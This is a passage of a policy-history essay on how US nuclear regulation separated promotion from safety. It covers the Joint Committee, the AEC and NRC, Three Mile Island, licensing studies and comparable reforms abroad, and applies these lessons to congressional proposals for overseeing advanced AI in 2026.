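### Did Congress simply choose promotion?

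On this explanation, Congress decided that the country should have a private nuclear industry, the Commission and the committee carried out that decision, and nobody captured anybody. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its short history of regulation, describes the 1954 Act as making the industry's growth "an urgent national goal". Sterling Cole, then the committee's chairman, told the House that the bill was chiefly intended to put a new industry on a solid legal footing.

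Congress had also argued about the bill at length. Mazuzan and Walker describe heated exchanges over whether the government should let private companies produce atomic power, and on what terms. Some legislators opposed the bill because they thought it would create a private monopoly and shut out public power. Members knew that they were helping an industry. In a 1960 national poll, a large majority of Americans favoured using atomic power to make electricity. Congress promoted the industry again when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and extended it in 1965.

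This explains the 1950s well without assuming that companies had corrupted the officials or even persuaded them. The Commission subsidised reactors because the law directed it to encourage them, and it regulated lightly partly because the law called for minimum regulation of demonstration reactors.

The argument that Congress chose promotion works less well as a general defence. The public debate in 1954 was about ownership. Members hardly discussed reactor safety, so Congress did not openly decide how much danger the public should accept. The choice also consisted largely of other members accepting a bill that the eighteen members of the Joint Committee had drafted.

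The 1965 vote is harder still to describe as an open choice. The House extended Price-Anderson by a wide margin, but members did not have the new estimates of how much damage a large reactor could do. They might well have voted the same way with the figures. The Act did not require the Commission to keep them from the public.

The statute was not the whole cause, because the Commission did not change course when Congress changed the law. It read the National Environmental Policy Act narrowly until a court intervened, and its existing commitments probably affected that reading.

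A statute can itself result from capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture to include both laws and their application, and note that many of Stigler's examples were laws passed to benefit particular trades. If companies had dictated the 1954 Act, the Commission's obedience to it would not show that it served the public. The Act's rules on fuel and patents make that unlikely, but companies did influence it.

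### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Expected in the 1950s | What happened | Expected after 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry captured both bodies | Companies get the terms they ask for | Partly: they won private reactors and insurance but not ownership of fuel | Safety policy protects the companies' investments | Partly: the Commission withheld the accident figures but later tightened its rules |
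| The committee led | Officials push reluctant companies | Largely, although Strauss also recruited companies | Members defend the programme they built | Yes, although utilities no longer needed a push |
| Congress chose promotion | The Commission promotes reactors within the law | Largely | The Commission adapts when the law changes | Not until the court ruled against it |

The most useful evidence comes from cases in which the companies and the officials wanted different things. When they agreed, almost any explanation fits.

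In 1954 the committee defeated the industry over who would own nuclear fuel. In 1956 private utilities got the result they wanted on the Gore-Holifield bill, with the committee divided and the administration on their side. At Hanford the committee got its plutonium reactor despite General Electric's warnings, and public utilities later built the generating plant that Congress had at first refused to fund. In 1974 the Commission tightened its emergency cooling rules after manufacturers had argued for years that their systems were good enough.

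The companies seem to have done best when officials were divided or already agreed with them, and they often lost when the committee or the Commission was determined to do something else. At least until the mid-1960s, that looks more like an alliance than industry control. After 1965 the companies had more to lose from strict safety rules and more ability to influence them, so weak capture becomes a more plausible description of some decisions.

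"Paired capture" fits the period as a whole better than the claim that the industry captured both bodies, because it does not depend on who started the alliance. The Commission and most of the committee wanted the industry to grow, and each was poorly placed to correct the other when growth conflicted with safety. Holifield's desire for nuclear power to succeed explains both why he fought private utilities over who should own reactors in 1956 and why he approved a letter that left out the accident figures in 1965.

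## Did separating promotion from regulation work?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975 with the regulatory staff, safety rules and unfinished licensing cases of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A company that had applied for a reactor permit in 1974 dealt with largely the same officials a year later. The NRC's first chairman, William Anders, had been one of the last AEC commissioners, and another of its first five commissioners, Marcus Rowden, had been the AEC's general counsel.

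The legal duties had changed more than the officials who carried them out. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and it did not build reactors or subsidise the companies it licensed. It also had its own research budget, $95 million in 1979, for checking companies' safety claims about their equipment. But Congress left the Atomic Energy Act in force, so the NRC still granted construction permits before companies had finished their designs, and still decided for itself what "adequate protection" of the public required.

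### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and people living nearby received very small doses of radiation.

The NRC had already seen a milder version of this accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its operators recovered in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure operators at other plants learned from this mistake.

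President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought that the agency, despite the 1974 law, was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. It also criticised the NRC's practice of labelling safety problems that affected several plants "generic", which allowed it to finish licensing a particular plant without solving them.

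The commissioner's remark suggests that the old attitudes had survived, which is unsurprising given that the same people kept the same jobs. The NRC's preoccupation with licensing may have had a simpler cause, since licences were its main product and companies with money tied up in a plant pressed for them, while nobody was pressing the agency to study a valve in Ohio. Removing the duty to promote would not have changed those pressures.

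Kemeny's inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers in 1980. The industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and train operators, so the NRC was not responsible for all the later improvements in safety.

The NRC could still put a company's convenience first after 27 years without any duty to promote the industry. In the autumn of 2001, its staff suspected that cracks might be letting corrosive water leak through the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. They drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year for an inspection, but the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector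 general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

### Did closer scrutiny make reactors safer?

Licensing certainly became slower. Benson collected the dates of every construction permit and operating licence and divided them according to the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971, which forced the Commission to review environmental effects properly:

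| Average length of review | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished before the ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under way at the time of the ruling | 40 months | 46 months |
| Application accepted after the ruling | 33 months | 82 months |

The ruling explains only part of the increase, because permit reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. Environmental paperwork also cannot explain why operating licence reviews kept getting longer through the 1970s, after regulators had learned to handle it.

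To test whether the longer reviews had any benefit, Benson counted the incident reports that 115 reactors sent to the NRC each month from 1984, when the reporting rules became uniform, to 2020. Operators must report events such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety systems and radioactive releases above the legal limit. Benson then compared reactors operating in the same year, allowing for their age and size, the experience of the firms that built them, the politics of the state and the type of owner.

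A reactor whose operating licence had taken 1 per cent longer to review had about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. Actual delays were long enough to make this a large effect. A review of 82 months, nearly four times as long as one of 21 months, would go with about 42 per cent fewer reports. Benson tried several other calculations, including some that allowed for construction cost, and the figure stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent.

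The length of the construction permit review had no measurable effect on the number of incidents. Benson suggests this is because companies had not finished their designs when they applied for permits. The operating licence review, by contrast, covered a nearly complete plant and set its specific operating limits. In the Fermi case, Justice Douglas had doubted that this second review could be a real check. If Benson's result reflects real scrutiny, the second review had some value, even though regulators were very unlikely to refuse a licence.

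Benson does not claim to have proved that longer reviews caused fewer incidents. A long review could reflect something other than scrutiny. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, the owner suspended construction for years after applying for its operating licences, and the review period includes that time. Utilities short of money also had reasons to let a review drag on. Few of the reported events are serious, so the study provides little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

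The method also cannot measure the effect of creating the NRC, because it compares reactors with each other in the same year, which removes any improvement that reached all of them at once. The rules on emergency cooling, for instance, applied to every plant, so the method would miss their benefits. Benson concludes that breaking up the alliance of utilities, Commission and Joint Committee advanced the goal of safer reactors. But that breakup involved the lawsuits, the citizens' groups and the state governments as well as the 1974 law, and the data cannot separate their effects.

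The industry did improve. The typical reactor sent about five reports a month in the mid-1980s and has sent about one every three months since 2001. Most of the fall came from the same reactors running better over time, and there was no sign that newer reactors were safer than older ones. Operators learned from experience and from each other. Reactors that regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in the electricity market sent about a sixth fewer reports, perhaps because a shutdown cost these owners more.

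### What objections achieved

In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), the economist Linda Cohen studied applications for construction permits from 1966 onwards, first to the Commission and then to the NRC. She sorted outside parties' objections by subject and recorded how the licensing boards handled them.

The boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about safety or the environment, by Benson's count from Cohen's figures, though the subtotals Cohen printed add up to 87. Only four objections won a major concession. The boards threw out some objections before the hearing started. In one case, a citizens' group in North Carolina filed 223 issues against a Duke Power plant, and the board admitted about a dozen.

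Yet cases in which somebody raised certain objections took much longer, even after Cohen allowed for the year of the application:

| Subject of the objection | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| Accidents, including emergency cooling | 11.2 months |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 7.1 months |
| The environmental impact statement | 6.4 months |
| Procedure, such as bias or late documents | No clear effect |

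The accident objections were associated with the longest delays, even though the boards dismissed all of them as outside the scope of an individual case, usually because they challenged a general rule. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulators' own doubts about reactor safety. When someone raised a question the regulators could not answer confidently, they discussed it at length and reviewed the plant more carefully, even though they formally ruled it out. If opponents had been holding up plants with legal tricks, the procedural complaints should have mattered most, because almost every well-funded opponent made them.

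This fits the Kemeny inquiry's finding that regulators knew about generic problems and had not settled them. It also means that an objector could lose and still make the regulators examine a plant more closely. But Cohen could not show that the extra care made plants safer, because few of them had been running long enough. Benson later found no link between permit delays and incidents, which is evidence against a safety benefit unless the answers given in one case improved every plant.

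Some of the licensing delay had no value. The uncontested application for Forked River in New Jersey took 37 months, mostly because the Commission needed 26 months to assemble a licensing board. Government auditors found about seven months of unnecessary delay in the handling of the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1974 application to build reactors at Hartsville. The NRC took 57 days to check that the application was complete, though its rules generally allowed 30, and another 33 days to publish a short notice.

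State governments added time too. Benson found that where a state had filed many more documents than usual, the operating licence review took about 9 per cent longer. From the 1970s, more liberal states took part most. Their main complaint was often that nobody could evacuate the area around a plant, as at Shoreham on Long Island. State involvement had no link with later incidents such as unexpected shutdowns, but an evacuation plan would not affect how often those happened.

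### Did the split make nuclear power expensive?

Utilities applied for 40 construction permits in 1974, nine in 1975, four in 1976 and one in 1977. The steep drop in 1975 coincided with the NRC's first year, but these numbers alone don't show that the NRC caused it.

The timing of the delays makes that unlikely. Cohen found that the average permit review rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to a peak of almost 38 months for those filed in 1970, then fell to under 27 months for those filed in 1973. The Commission's staff issued 36 new guides on designing and building nuclear plants in 1973, more than were issued in any later year. Most of the growth in regulation therefore came while one agency was still responsible for both promotion and regulation.

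The oil embargo of October 1973 better explains the collapse in orders. Electricity demand fell short of the utilities' forecasts, and a reactor took ten to twelve years to plan and build. Utilities had trouble borrowing for plants they might not need. In the 1980s high interest rates, weaker demand and large overruns led them to abandon many reactors already under construction.

Licensing delays raised the cost of nuclear plants. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), estimated that each extra month of permit review raised the cost of a plant by about 0.8 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office put the increase at about a third of 1 per cent, and a Rand Corporation study cast doubt on whether permit time mattered much. On these figures, the rise in review time from 13 to 38 months would have added between almost nothing and 22 per cent.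 Cohen's estimate is also shaky because most of the plants in her sample were unfinished, so she had to use the utilities' cost forecasts.

The thesis and the article give different figures for the delay associated with accident objections. The thesis's figure of 18 months implies that the objections raised costs by about 16 per cent, while the article's figure of 11 months implies an increase of about 10 per cent.

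The changes that regulators ordered after Three Mile Island were much more expensive. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites research that they multiplied the cost of plants then under construction by 2.8. This is the best candidate for a cost of the split, because an agency that also had to promote reactors might have ordered fewer changes. But that agency would still have had to respond to an accident that had frightened the whole country. Even the old Commission, which also promoted reactors, had applied the emergency cooling rule to plants that already had licences, and one utility closed a reactor near New York City rather than pay for the equipment.

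Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who supports building more reactors, blames the high cost of American reactors on several federal policies, including environmental reviews and design changes that regulators demand during construction. He also blames borrowing costs and the habit of starting to build before the design is finished. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, workers had to redo between 40 and 80 per cent of the components because the drawings kept changing. None of these causes depends on whether the regulator also promotes the industry. The practice of starting with an unfinished design goes back to the old Commission's conditional permits.

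### A new joint committee?

Pielke's stronger complaint about the end of the Joint Committee is that no committee of Congress has been responsible for nuclear policy as a whole since 1977. Several committees share authority over environmental reviews, for example, and none has a particular duty to consider how the reviews affect reactors. In 2005 Congress created insurance against regulatory delay for the first six advanced reactors, and twenty years later it had not extended it to any others.

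One of Pielke's options is a Joint Committee on Nuclear Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives divided evenly between the parties. It would write laws on civilian nuclear energy, oversee the agencies, and have explicit authority over environmental law as it applies to the NRC's licences. Pielke says that no formal proposal for a nuclear successor to the old committee has appeared in the congressional record since 1977.

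Congress has been more active than this suggests. In 1972 it responded to the backlog that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling by letting the Commission, for about a year, issue temporary operating licences without environmental reviews. It also passed loan guarantees for reactors in 2005 and a major licensing law in 2024, both without a joint committee. Dividing the work among committees has made it harder to write one comprehensive policy, but it has not prevented Congress from helping the industry.

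Pielke recognises that the old arrangement mixed promotion with regulation, and says the new committee would have only legislative and oversight powers. That limit would not remove the danger, because the old Joint Committee could not license or build reactors either. It failed as an overseer because its members wanted the same thing as the agency. Pielke presents the new committee as part of a "nuclear forward agenda", and his other options include automatic approval, subject to safety findings, when the NRC misses a deadline. A committee created to carry out that agenda would start with much the same mission as the old one.

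An even party balance would not help much either. It protects a minority party from the majority, but support for nuclear power now crosses party lines, as it did on the old committee.

### Planes, oil rigs and Japanese reactors

Other governments and agencies have tried to separate promotion from safety since 1975. Three of the best-known cases followed disasters:

| Case | Disaster | Before | After |
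|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1996 | ValuJet crash in Florida, 110 dead | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to foster air commerce and keep it safe | The same agency, with safety as its highest priority and no duty to foster air commerce |
| US offshore drilling, 2010-11 | Deepwater Horizon blowout, 11 dead and a huge oil spill | One agency leased the seabed, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs | Three separate offices, all in the Interior Department |
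| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Fukushima meltdowns | The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | An independent Nuclear Regulation Authority with five commissioners |

The aviation reform changed the least. Congress rewrote the FAA's duties but kept the agency whole, and still told it to encourage civil aeronautics. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the next two decades. Better warning equipment and a joint safety programme with the airlines probably contributed more to this than the new wording.

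The wording also did not stop the FAA from relying on manufacturers. It had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, and it extended this practice after 1996. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system that few pilots knew about pushed the planes' noses down. A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, and that some Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had not passed on safety concerns. Congress tightened the rules on such employees that December.

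For offshore drilling, the conflict was partly about money, because the agency that inspected the rigs also brought in billions of dollars a year for the government. Separating these jobs directly addressed that conflict, at least on paper, but the results were disappointing. Government auditors reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019 the bureau, under a director who wanted to reduce the burden on companies, relaxed some of the blowout-prevention rules it had adopted three years earlier. The leasing office and the safety bureau answered to the same secretary, so a change of administration could push both in the same direction.

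No spill of the same size has occurred in American waters since, but there had been nothing like it for decades before 2010 either. Such accidents are too rare to show within a few years whether a reform has worked.

The strongest evidence comes from Japan. An inquiry appointed by its parliament concluded in 2012 that the power companies had effectively captured the old regulator. Most of the new authority's first staff came from that regulator, as the NRC's had come from the Commission. But the law barred them, after a transition period, from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so their careers no longer depended on those ministries.

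The new authority wrote stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors. None of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident restarted under these standards until August 2015, and most were still closed ten years after that. The old American Commission almost never refused a reactor outright. In November 2024 the Japanese authority refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 plant.

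Public anger, court cases and local governors also kept Japanese reactors closed, so the authority's independence was not the only reason they stayed shut. That independence has also come under pressure. In 2023 the government moved the limit on how long reactors may operate into a law run by the industry ministry, and let owners exclude the years their reactors had been shut down from the total. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one.

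The cases suggest that moving safety staff out of the promoters' control and giving them careers of their own does more than rewriting an agency's duties. The evidence is limited because a disaster came just before every reform except the American nuclear split, and a disaster would have made officials more cautious for a while whatever Congress or parliament did. Three Mile Island came four years after that split and probably changed the NRC more than the law that created it.

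### Back towards promotion

In the 2020s both parties in Washington wanted more reactors, partly because of climate change, competition with China and the electricity demand of data centres. The NRC had been created to separate regulation from promotion, and critics now objected to that separation, saying that a regulator responsible only for safety had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors. The NRC had taken about six years on average to decide on combined licences, which allow a company to build and operate a reactor.

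Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House. The Act set shorter timetables for some reviews and ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. In its new statement, adopted in January 2025, the NRC says it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The Act did not restore the AEC's old duty to encourage companies to build reactors, and the NRC still cannot subsidise them, but its officials now have to consider what is lost when they reject a project.

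President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, told it to rewrite its regulations and made it harder for the agency to demand changes during construction. The order also set a national goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the capacity in 2024. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman, although commissioners' fixed terms were supposed to protect them from this kind of pressure.

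The 1975 split has also partly weakened because the agency that promotes reactors now oversees the safety of some private ones. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's reactor development, approves the safety of its own nuclear facilities. Since 2025 it has used this power for test reactors that private companies design and build, and that it wants to succeed. The Commission was in a similar position with its demonstration reactors in the 1950s.

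In November 2026 the House passed six more nuclear bills, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. One would make the Department of Energy publish its decisions on authorising nuclear facilities within 24 hours, which would at least let outsiders follow them. Others would simplify licensing for uranium enrichment and for some plants that reprocess used fuel, and raise the pay of senior NRC staff.

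The other two bills would cut back the reforms that Congress adopted in 1957, after the fight over the Fermi reactor. H.R. 5549 would end required hearings on uncontested applications, though people whose interests a reactor affects could still request a hearing. Congress took a similar step in 1962, when it stopped requiring a hearing on every operating licence.

H.R. 9613 would let the outside experts on the Reactor Safeguards Committee decline to review matters that do not merit their attention. It would also direct them towards new or noteworthy questions about reactor design that are important for safety and that they have not already settled. Some Democrats had objected to a similar bill months earlier, as Patteson reported in *Democrats sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of new nuclear reactors* (2026). Trump's order had also told the NRC to reduce the committee to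 the minimum the law requires.

There is a good case for letting experts concentrate on new problems, because their time is scarce and a full review of each plant built to one approved design would mostly repeat the first. But at the Fermi reactor, a small part missing from the drawings led to fuel melting, which is a reason for caution. Expert review is also a more secure safeguard if the experts, rather than the NRC's chairman or the White House, decide what to skip.

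The ADVANCE Act is law and the executive order binds the NRC, but the six bills had passed only the House when the committee announced the votes on 9 November. They still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature, and any that do not get both before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

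## What does the case suggest for the oversight of advanced AI?

On 7 December 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for a Joint Committee on AI with members from both parties and both chambers. She wrote on Substack that it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry", and cited what Congress did about nuclear energy in the 1940s (Slotkin, 2026). *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she also wants an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China.

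The precedent differs somewhat from Slotkin's description. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could not pass laws, though Congress nearly always passed the bills the committee's members agreed on. It oversaw an agency rather than an industry, because the country had no nuclear power industry when Congress created the committee. It also spent most of its thirty years trying to speed a technology up, whereas Slotkin wants to slow one down. The same powers could serve either purpose, depending on what the members wanted.

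### Proposals for a committee

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The party's senators were soon debating how to set guardrails on AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership, also proposed a joint committee. It would draw on a range of experts to develop legislation, while the existing committees would get stronger powers to oversee AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026).

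Other senators prefer a select committee, which a chamber sets up for one subject, often for a limited time, and which may or may not have the power to report bills. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one in September, as Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported. The Office of Senator Gallego published a similar request from Ruben Gallego of Arizona. His committee would hold hearings on national security and study the effects of AI on jobs, children, elections and energy. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee in a letter of 19 November, which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) released. He said it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". (Bourke Hickenlooper, who once chaired the old Joint Committee, was a Republican from Iowa.)

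In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues for a body that combines the two ideas. The think tank is worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thinks the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. However, joint select committees have a poor record on hard questions. In 2011 Congress gave one until 23 November to agree on how to reduce the federal deficit, and promised that both chambers would vote on its bill without amending it. Its twelve members could not agree on a bill.

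In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes starting outside Congress, with a bipartisan commission of members from government and the private sector. She cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have also drafted three serious bills on the most advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in strictness:

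- The FRONTIER Act, in the version revised by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

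MONITOR is the closest to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, because a company would need the government's permission before it could sell its product. MONITOR's choice of the Commerce Department also recalls the act, because that department both promotes and regulates industry. By law, it exists to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI systems. It also decides which advanced chips companies may not sell abroad.

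The department already has a small AI testing body. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A bipartisan bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would give it a permanent legal basis. According to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), the centre would work to accelerate AI innovation and also develop governance standards. The Senate Commerce Committee adds that it would promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories to support economic growth and national security.

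Helping companies write voluntary standards does not conflict much with promoting their business. The conflict would become serious if the centre, or a regulator that depended on it for staff and evidence, had to decide whether to block a model. The Atomic Energy Commission was in this position from the 1950s, when its safety reviewers relied on research by the division that developed reactors.

The department's dealings with the chip maker Nvidia are already in dispute. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes a 23 November statement in which Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, promised to investigate the company and an alleged abuse of power by the department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick. Whether or not he is right, a safety regulator that answered to the same secretary would start with some of that distrust.

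### The last attempt to copy the Joint Committee

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission thought the two congressional intelligence committees were too weak to oversee the spy agencies, and it presented the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as the model for a replacement. A spokesman told Roll Call that the old committee "had a lot of prestige" and a lot of power. The commission also said it would accept a separate committee in each chamber, if each could both authorise and fund programmes. It wanted these committees to be small, with members who served indefinitely.

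The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy never controlled the money. The House Appropriations Committee did, and one of the Appropriations Committee's hearings in 1956 revealed the Reactor Safeguards Committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor. The 9/11 Commission's version of the Joint Committee would have controlled the money too, which would have made it more powerful than the original and removed the one committee that had regularly second-guessed the Joint Committee.

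Congress turned down both options. The Senate ended its eight-year limit on service on the Intelligence Committee and called for an intelligence subcommittee within Appropriations, but none was created. From 2007 to 2011 the House had a panel that combined members of its intelligence and appropriations committees but could only make recommendations. A senior Republican Senate aide had predicted the resistance, saying that nobody wanted to serve on a joint committee, that the atomic one had not been very effective, and that a joint committee on intelligence would weaken oversight.

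The aide was probably wrong about the atomic committee's effectiveness, at least at getting its way. But the episode suggests how hard it would be to create a strong joint committee on AI. In 1946 atomic energy was a new subject, and only a few committees had a claim to it. In 2026 AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, and many chairmen would have to give up power over bills.

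### How AI differs from the atom

| | Atomic energy | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government alone could own reactors until 1954 and their fuel until 1964 | Private companies own the leading models |
| Secret knowledge | The Commission, the military and the Joint Committee held it | The companies hold most of it |
| Size of industry | No nuclear power industry existed in 1946 | The industry includes some of the most valuable companies in the world |
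| Government as customer | The government paid for almost everything at first | The government is one large customer among many |
| Committees and states | One committee wrote the laws, and federal courts stopped states from limiting radiation | Dozens of committees and subcommittees have a claim, and states pass their own AI safety laws |

The second row matters most for anyone who wants to copy the 1946 Act. The Commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and this gave the committee a great deal of information because the Commission owned the laboratories and knew what went on in them. An AI regulator would know only what companies reported and what its own evaluators found. A committee with the same legal right could learn everything the regulator knew and still miss a dangerous result that a company had not reported.

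In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. One signatory, Common Cause, had called the Joint Committee a "huckster" fifty years earlier. The SAFE AI draft would partly address this complaint, because evaluators working inside the companies could see some of what the companies do not report.

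### Who might capture an AI regulator?

Reactor manufacturers learned their business in government laboratories, whereas government officials often have to learn about AI from the companies that build it. AI companies also have far more money for politics than the reactor makers had in the 1950s. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million. That October, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

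Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence what problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

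These answers record what experts believed, so they would not pass Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's test for proving capture, but they do describe a likely mechanism. Companies can set the agenda and control information without bribes and with little open lobbying, as long as officials depend on them to learn what the risks are.

Companies also try to write their own rules. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested at a Senate hearing that the industry could work out the right standards itself, according to the IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. By October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was circulating its own draft of a federal AI bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release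 of a dangerous model legally harder. The draft alone does not prove capture, since legislators knew who had written it and its leak drew wide criticism from AI safety advocates.

Baird argues that when an industry warns about its own products and asks for regulation, this should end the debate over whether government should act, because industries do not usually do this. George Stigler thought that industries usually do seek regulation and get it in a form that suits them. The nuclear record partly supports both views. General Electric backed public hearings on reactors in 1957, when it also needed an insurance law so badly that it threatened to stop work on a power station. A company can be sincere about a danger and still want rules that are easier for it to meet than for its rivals.

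The legislators might also share the companies' goal without any pressure from them. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and 2026, has talked about AI much as Chet Holifield talked about atomic power in the 1950s. The committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes him asking, "And so the question is, which nation wins the race?" Cruz also talked about managing risks, as Holifield did.

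Democrats use some of the same language. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wants to race China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. The select committee Gallego proposed would study how the country could set safeguards and remain the leader in AI. Wanting both is reasonable, but it would give the overseers a milder version of the Commission's dual mandate. If the two aims conflicted, fear of losing to China would push the overseers towards the companies' side.

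Government contracts could push the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small for such companies, so for now the government has much less influence over them than the Atomic Energy Commission had over its contractors. But The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that a commission advising Congress on China called for a far larger programme, like the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence, with long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. If Congress adopted the proposal, the government would be promoting, buying and regulating the same technology, as it did with reactors.

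### Where the comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern arms races and international treaties, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas she identifies. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that an analogy can still be useful, for instance as a warning about institutions that failed or as a way to make a radical proposal easier to imagine. The Joint Committee can serve both purposes, since Slotkin uses it to make a powerful new committee look normal, while its history is mostly a warning.

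Two of the differences limit how much of nuclear oversight can be applied to AI. Uranium and plutonium are scarce materials that a government can count and guard, but anyone can copy a model once its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are public. The Atomic Energy Commission could stop a reactor by refusing a licence, but refusing a licence for an AI model would not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The specialised chips used to train large models are more like uranium, since few companies make them.

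AI products also change much faster than nuclear reactors did. A power reactor took ten to twelve years to plan and build in the 1970s, and the licensing process could fit inside that period. AI companies release major models several times a year. If regulators took 13 months to review each one, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the permit applications it received in 1966, the company would have replaced the model long before they finished.

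### Separating the promoter from the regulator

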